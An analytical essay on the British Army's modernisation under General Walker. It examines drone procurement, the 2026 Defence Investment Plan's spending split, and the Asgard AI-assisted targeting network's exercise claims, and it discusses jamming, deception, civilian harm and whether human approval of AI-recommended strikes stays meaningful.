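According to Forces News, the Ministry of Defence said the new force was more effective than the old one in joint wargames with Estonia. But the deployment will also grow from about 800 people to 1,200, and a force 50% larger should achieve more whatever vehicles it uses. The result therefore supports Walker's argument only if the forces compared in the wargames were of similar size.

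Forces News' *What's really going on with Britain's main battle tanks in Estonia?* cites sources who say the change really comes from the programme to convert Challenger 2s into Challenger 3s. Tanks that are being converted cannot be deployed to Estonia. If the sources are right, the move is weaker evidence of what the Army has learned from Ukraine than the ministers' explanation suggests, though it could still be a good idea even if a shortage of tanks prompted it.

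The new force is also more consistent with Walker's defence of armour than it seems, because its first task would be to stop an attack, while his case for armoured formations rests on taking ground back. But its equipment does not yet match the concept. *Few platform changes made as UK forces in Estonia seek to shed armour* (Hill, 2026) reports that, with just over six months to go, the force had made few changes to its vehicles and weapons.

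### What the Army has bought

Walker has had more direct influence over smaller purchases. Task Force Rapstone, his headquarters' buying team, uses methods that worked in supplying Ukraine and takes much of its list of things to buy from Project AKSA. Under AKSA, each formation gets the freedom and money to solve its most pressing tactical problems, and every brigade works with several companies. The project aims to test equipment, improve it and issue it to soldiers within one financial year.

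In January 2026 Walker said that more than £200 million had gone through Rapstone since the previous September to equip forces that might deploy in support of Ukraine. In June he put the figure for attritable and consumable systems at £300 million over six months, and stressed that suppliers had delivered the equipment as well as signed the contracts. The two periods may overlap, so adding the sums could count some of the money twice. By June soldiers had 10,000 small drones, the fifty electronic warfare systems and enough counter-drone equipment for a brigade.

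The drones have already changed some training. Units on exercise in Kenya in 2025 switched off the usual simulated reconnaissance and strikes because they had enough real sensors and drones. Walker admitted that nobody had planned to use this as a measure of success, but it is still better evidence than a purchase total because it shows soldiers using the equipment.

Ten thousand drones are roughly one for every seven regular soldiers. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* puts Ukrainian use at about 200,000 drones a month, a rate that would exhaust the Army's stock in a day and a half. The stock would last longer than that because some British drones are reusable and an army of this size would not fight on a front as long as Ukraine's, but in heavy fighting it would probably still run out within days or weeks.

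The September 2026 orders added the 1,025 small drones already mentioned, including 670 Skydio X10s, which a soldier can have ready to fly in under a minute. The ministry counts these as part of Rapstone, which it says aims to get equipment from industry to the front line within 24 months. Although quick for British procurement, that is slow for a war in which, by Walker's account, the enemy has a countermeasure ready by the third encounter.

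The same announcement included a much larger contract, under which the drone maker Tekever will supply up to 24 AR5 surveillance drones by 2029 for up to £400 million, starting with six. The AR5s will replace the ageing Watchkeeper. The full contract works out at about £16.7 million per aircraft, not far below Walker's price for a tank, though it may well cover more than the aircraft. Drones like this are attritable mainly in the sense that losing one would not kill a crew. An army with 24 of them could not lose many before it lost its long-range surveillance.

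### The Defence Investment Plan

Rapstone's purchases are small beside the government's main spending programme for 2026 to 2030, which it published on 30 June 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promises more than £5 billion for uncrewed systems across all three services. It also adopts Walker's three layers by name, so his idea has become official policy. The sums for the Army's main fighting equipment suggest how far the money has followed:

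| Programme | Layer | 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer armoured vehicles | Crewed | £2.2bn |
| Close support artillery | Crewed | £1.3bn |
| Ajax armoured vehicles | Crewed | £1.1bn |
| Challenger 3 tanks | Crewed | £1.1bn |
| Apache attack helicopters | Crewed | £1.1bn |
| CORVUS surveillance drones | Uncrewed | £450m |
| Land Lethality Pipeline (cheap expendable systems) | Uncrewed | £400m |
| NYX armed drones to fly with Apaches | Uncrewed | £220m |
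| One-way effectors | Uncrewed | £210m |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | Uncrewed | £150m |

The crewed programmes come to £6.8 billion and the uncrewed ones to £1.43 billion, or about 17% of the total. That figure overstates the Army's spending on uncrewed weapons, because the Army shares the Land Lethality Pipeline with the commandos and special forces, and the one-way effectors with the Navy and the RAF. An official who briefed reporters on the plan said "we're spending like crazy" on Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3, according to *UK DIP 2026* (Fiorenza, 2026).

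The split looks less uneven if ammunition counts. Walker describes the consumable layer as cheap, one-way effectors, but the ministry's definition also includes missiles, rockets and shells. That makes the 40% target easier to reach, since the Army already fires shells. The plan has £6.4 billion for "wider munitions" across all three services and doesn't give the Army's share. For the table to show an even split, the Army would have to get about £5.4 billion of that, which seems unlikely because the Navy and the RAF need munitions too.

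Walker's deadline is 2030, so he does not need an even split in every year before then. But the plan runs to spring 2030, and much of its money will go on finishing vehicle programmes that began long before he took the job. The ministry has deliberately left some of its later spending open and expects to invest at least £36 billion in new land equipment between 2030 and 2035, so a large shift is more likely then.

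NYX is the part of the plan closest to Walker's helicopter example. It should provide up to 24 armed drones by 2030, at an average of at least £9 million each. The plan also gives Rapstone an extra £50 million over twelve months, partly for FPV drones and interceptors. Walker has asked for hundreds of millions a year.

### Making enough of them

In November 2026 Al Carns, a former defence minister, warned that Britain was falling dangerously behind in producing military drones, according to PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026). A year earlier, while still a minister, he had told MPs that production was accelerating, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain accelerating military drone production*. Britain bought 10,000 drones in 2024 and had since raised the figure to 100,000, he said in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to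 Questions* (2025), but those drones were going to Ukraine. Walker's own soldiers had a tenth as many by the following June.

Manufacturers need orders before they can expand. *Cost, speed and scale* (2026), a July 2026 comment to the Financial Times published by RUSI, said that the big drone companies were still on relatively small contracts and that "large-scale contracts are not coming through", which hampered their attempts to expand. The plan's figures support this. If the Army, the commandos and the special forces spent the whole £400 million Land Lethality Pipeline on drones at Walker's £1,000 each, they would get 400,000 over four years, about two months' supply at Ukraine's rate. At £15,600 each, they would get fewer than 26,000, about four days' supply.

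Buying many more drones now would mean stockpiling them, which Barrons opposes. He prefers making them when needed, which requires paying for factories that can expand quickly and keeping them busy with smaller, regular orders. Ministers accept this in principle. The UK Defence Journal's *UK must be able to make millions of drones says Pollard* reported that Luke Pollard told MPs the ministry was working on the ability to mass-produce drones.

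Walker made much the same case in January 2026, when he repeated what a former head of Ukraine's general staff had told him. The Ukrainian said Russia had already accounted for NATO's front lines in its plans and would take the alliance seriously only when it saw factories producing at wartime rates.

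## Faster targeting by software: what the exercises measured

Even with enough weapons, the Army has to find targets before they move. Walker's answer is Asgard, a project that links sensors, AI-assisted decision software and weapons into one targeting system. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* (2025) describes the slow process it is meant to replace, which soldiers call "swivel chairing". When troops see a target that their own weapons can't reach, they report it to a headquarters. There an artillery officer works out which guns are in range, a legal adviser considers the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians, and other staff keep shells and aircraft out of each other's way. Each knows part of the answer and has to turn round to tell the others.

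### From the drone to the weapon

The 4th Light Brigade took a prototype to Estonia in May 2025. According to Calibre Defence, a target passed through it like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone filmed the ground. Software called Altra picked out a possible target in the video and sent its details in a standard format that other programs could read.
2. A program called Lattice passed the message between the different systems over newly bought radios. Soldiers could also see the target on a digital map on an Android phone.
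3. The commander followed the battle on Sitaware, command software the Army already had, and decided which targets mattered most.
4. A program called PRIISM handled the legal review, the estimate of harm to civilians and the choice of weapon.
5. The order to fire went to the artillery's fire control system or to an HX-2 strike drone.

Army representatives told Rozouvan (2025), in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, that the sensor could be a radar or a soldier's eyes instead of a drone, and that AI then helps to identify and rank the targets and suggests weapons for them. This shortens the time between seeing a target and firing at it, but not the weapon's flight time.

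The Army built the prototype quickly. By Walker's account, it was discussing the idea in July 2024 and decided to go ahead in August. The Defence Secretary announced the project in October, and companies were under contract in January 2025. The brigade used the prototype in May on Exercise Hedgehog, about ten months after the first discussions and four months after the contracts. Those four months are within the twenty weeks Walker allows for turning ideas into training, though much of the software and many of the drones already existed.

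### The wider network

Asgard is the Army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, the planned network joining sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. The Navy and the RAF have their own projects. POST (2026), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example. A warship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and shoots some down. Its data goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and send an RAF jet after the rest, while troops at the base prepare their air defences.

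In May 2025 the government pledged more than £1 billion for the web, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. Janes reports that the 2026 investment plan gives it £1.8 billion over the four financial years to spring 2030. Ministers promised a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. The web will depend on the Digital Backbone, a separate programme of shared computing and data services that POST says is behind schedule.

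Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (RUSI, November 2026) found that the web had strong foundations but gaps in putting the plans into practice. In 2025, a RUSI commentary that WiredGov reprinted as *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* complained of a "dearth of outcome metrics". Outsiders therefore have to judge the idea mainly by a few figures from exercises.

### Four exercises, four kinds of number

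| Exercise | Who took part | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog, Estonia, May 2025 | 4th Light Brigade in the field, with the Asgard prototype | The brigade can act "10 times faster and 10 times further" than a year before |
| Project Convergence, reported June 2025 | Headquarters of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps (ARRC), with three linked programs | Time per target cut from 16 minutes to 4; ten times as many targets a day |
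| Arrcade Strike, London, May 2026 | ARRC headquarters, commanding a largely simulated force | Planning cycle cut from 72 hours to 1; 24 targets a day raised tenfold |
| Haraka Storm, Kenya, reported November 2026 | 4th Light Brigade, with two ground robots connected to Asgard | Targeting process ten times faster |

Walker is the source for all of these except the Kenya figure, which comes from the company that makes the robots.

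Hedgehog was a large field exercise, with more than 3,000 British soldiers and troops from 12 other NATO countries. The Estonian division's commander, Major General Indrek Sirel, said that Asgard improved his troops' situational awareness and processed data faster, which is useful support from an ally but not a measurement. Walker did not say what was timed to get the figure of "10 times faster", or whether it was timed at Hedgehog. Other descriptions of the improvement vary. In the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, Walker said that what once took hours now took minutes. A senior officer told Rozouvan that "hours or even days" had become "seconds or minutes". Cutting an hour to six minutes is a tenfold improvement, while cutting a day to one minute is 1,440-fold.

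The extra distance may be due more to a new weapon than to software. The Army's 250 km one-way effectors came from the same project, and if the brigade's previous weapons reached 25 km, the new ones would account for the whole tenfold increase.

Project Convergence, a series of experiments led by the US Army, produced the clearest result, because Walker named what was timed and gave the figures before and after. The headquarters engaged each target four times as fast but dealt with ten times as many in a day, so the faster engagements leave a factor of 2.5 unexplained. Walker's explanation is that the software also reduced the mental work between missions. That is plausible, since a staff taking the old 16 minutes per target without a break would get through 90 a day, far more than the 24 he later gave as a corps's old rate.

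Arrcade Strike was a command post exercise, which tests a headquarters rather than the troops it commands. For three weeks the staff worked on disused platforms at Charing Cross Underground station. According to the British Army's *Deep Underground*, they practised commanding operations involving around 100,000 people. The UK Defence Journal's *British Army runs NATO corps HQ in London Tube station* reported that the exercise was set in a fictional war in 2030. The headquarters also had a link to real troops exercising in Estonia.

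Walker was delighted with the result. He recalled predicting that Asgard would double the Army's reach and speed, and added, "I was wrong." He joked that he did not know what the staff would do with the 71 hours they had saved on planning. The divisions and brigades could use that time to read the plan, rehearse it and move their fuel and ammunition. They still have to do this work, so cutting planning from 72 hours to one will not make a corps fight 72 times as fast. Walker did not say whether the one-hour plans were as good as the three-day ones.

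In Kenya, two tracked or wheeled robots became the first ground robots to send targets into Asgard, according to West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*. The soldiers also used one as a remote sentry to watch a supply route. The maker, ARX Robotics, said that the robots made the targeting process ten times faster. It was probably comparing this with the old process, since a tenfold gain on top of the one Walker had already reported for the same brigade would make targeting a hundred times faster than in 2024. If so, much of the gain came from Asgard. Kenya provides better evidence that the robots could connect to Asgard than that they made targeting faster.

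### What 240 targets a day would mean

According to Walker's figures from Arrcade Strike, a corps that used to attack one target an hour can now attack one every six minutes, or 240 a day. He said the only limit was the munitions available.

The supply of munitions is a severe limit. Even if the Army meets Walker's aim of halving the munitions used on each target, attacking ten times as many targets will use five times as many munitions a day. If 90% of the drones fail, the illustrative rate used earlier for the tank, 240 successful strikes would take 2,400 drones. Defence sources said at the time of the exercise that Britain had enough drones to fight for a week at a few hundred a day, according to Newswav's *Nato tests 'deep strike' missile operations from London Tube station*. If that means 300 a day, Britain had about 2,100 drones, which the corps would use up in less than a day. The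 corps would also have shells, missiles and its allies' weapons, but Calibre Defence had already made the point in 2025 that Asgard shortened the search for Russian vehicles without giving the brigade enough to fire at them.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) considers a Russian combined arms army, the formation Walker has suggested a British brigade should be able to defeat. At full strength, its headquarters alone would provide 40 to 45 targets, including reserve sites. Russia's 6th Combined Arms Army also has 170 drone crews. A corps attacking 240 targets a day could in theory attack all of these in under 24 hours.

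Tollast and colleagues point to some evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can draw reconnaissance away from more valuable targets, such as supply depots. They warn that fast, decentralised targeting could wear an enemy down without defeating him. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 lends some support to their warning. Some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds, but in August Tollast and colleagues did not think the result could yet be called a strategic victory.

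### Jamming, decoys and an enemy who reacts

Exercises are a good way to find out whether programs can exchange data, whether soldiers can use them and how long a task takes under known conditions. They can also test a network under attack, if the organisers jam the radios, plant decoys and count the mistakes. The Army has not published results of such tests for Asgard.

Calibre Defence thought jamming was an unresolved weakness, because Asgard depends on radio links and it was not clear how the system would work if the Russians blocked or degraded them. The Army's older Bowman radios also carry too little data for Asgard. In June 2026 Walker said that Asgard was "only as good as the networks that feed it" and that soldiers had received £100 million worth of new radios. These should ease the shortage of capacity, but that does not show how well they would perform under heavy Russian jamming.

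Deception could be harder to deal with. Tollast and colleagues expect the enemy to send out false radio and radar signals, and direction-finding equipment is less accurate at long range. A headquarters that detects what seems to be a command post may therefore need a drone or satellite to check, and other staff will want the same drone. Waiting for that check could use up the time the software saved.

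Skipping the second look would be dangerous at this pace. If 5% of approved targets were wrong, to use an illustrative figure, the corps would make about one mistake a day at 24 targets a day and 12 at 240. Getting back to about one a day would mean cutting the error rate to 0.5%. Some mistakes would waste a missile on a decoy, and others would kill civilians or friendly troops. Walker did not say how many targets were attacked wrongly, and without that number, the total attacked per day is a poor measure.

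A real enemy would also adapt once it understood what Asgard was good at finding, within three encounters if Walker is right. Exercises can reproduce this only if the people playing the enemy are free to study the system and keep changing their tactics, preferably from one exercise to the next.

### AI and the data it needs

In June 2026 Walker described his programme as a "very big, bold bet" on new technology, directed by autonomous software and "fuelled by the power of frontier AI". After returning from Ukraine, however, Sylvia argued in a November 2026 piece for RUSI that AI had mattered less to Ukraine's success than joining its systems and data together under a strong authority. Ukraine rarely uses AI beyond narrow tasks such as machine vision.

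The Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret for shooting down drones, can in theory find and attack a drone by itself, but its users rarely, if ever, let it. Remote operators usually aim the gun instead. Technicians told Sylvia that they lacked good data to train its software, and Russia keeps changing the drones it sends.

Sylvia's comments on planning software are relevant to the 72-hour claim. Ukrainian teams are experimenting with AI tools that propose courses of action. The tools are promising, but they help only when they receive enough relevant data, the staff know their strengths and limits, and the models work well enough under those conditions. Ukraine's units often cannot supply reliable data even for routine reports, partly because they have developed so many of their own systems. A headquarters in London, planning for a simulated force, presumably knows much more about where its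 brigades are than a Ukrainian headquarters does. AI models are improving quickly and may cope better with gaps, but units still have to get the missing reports to headquarters.

Besides buying radios, Walker has published technical rules that companies must follow to connect to the Army's network, and he says the US Army has agreed to adopt its data standards. He has the authority to impose standards on Asgard, but POST says that Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the National Armaments Director's group lead the Digital Targeting Web. RUSI's paper on the targeting web recommends giving its leaders more power to align budgets and organisations across defence. The part of Ukraine's experience that Sylvia values most is therefore the hardest for Walker to copy on his own.

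### Who says yes

Walker also told the June 2026 conference that Asgard was the foundation of a headquarters "where humans increasingly get to say yes or no". British policy requires "meaningful human control" of systems that use AI, including human responsibility and accountability, according to POST, and Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human intervention. Tollast and colleagues explain that the Ministry of Defence applies this policy through what it calls "context-appropriate human involvement", which can vary with the situation.

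A person approves or rejects each target, but this control is meaningful only if that person has the time and information to say no. At 240 targets a day, one officer on a 12-hour shift would face 120 decisions, with six minutes for each. If a proper review took 30 minutes, the headquarters would need to run five reviews at once, and more in a busy hour. An officer who has correctly agreed with the software a hundred times may also come to rely on it too much and check the next recommendation less carefully.

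Some people building the web want to go further. Slides that officials showed to industry in March 2026 listed "automation by default, human by exception" as one of the web's principles. Another was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think this misunderstands what safeguards are for. They argue that legal reviews and security checks are extra steps, so they cannot speed up targeting.

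They are right that a check takes time. But software could run several checks at once, and lawyers could do some of the work before the battle, for example by listing hospitals that nobody may strike. Targeting could then become faster than it is today with every check still in place. Some practitioners, however, told the RUSI researchers that they doubted such rigorous safeguards were needed at all, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules. That is an argument for fewer checks, which faster software does not justify.

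Tollast and colleagues also expect the decisions to move down the ranks. In Iraq and Afghanistan, ministers and senior officers became used to close involvement in sensitive strikes. They could not do this in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, so mid-level and even junior commanders would have to approve most of them. According to POST, Ukraine's government says its Delta system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, or one every 43 seconds, which is too many for a single headquarters to examine properly. Ministers would still take the blame when a strike went wrong, and pictures of it would be on social media at once. Tollast and colleagues suggest that ministers who find this uncomfortable should at least set more precise limits in advance.

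Early American experience is not encouraging for supporters of AI targeting, who hope it will protect civilians because software can examine much more data about each target than a person can. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when US forces introduced AI into their targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. In the 2026 war with Iran, strikes on a school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, according to Newsweek, and people still dispute what part AI played.

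The Army can find out before a war how well its own officers would do. At the next Arrcade Strike, the organisers could slip decoys, ambulances and friendly vehicles into the list of recommended targets and count how many the officers refuse to strike.
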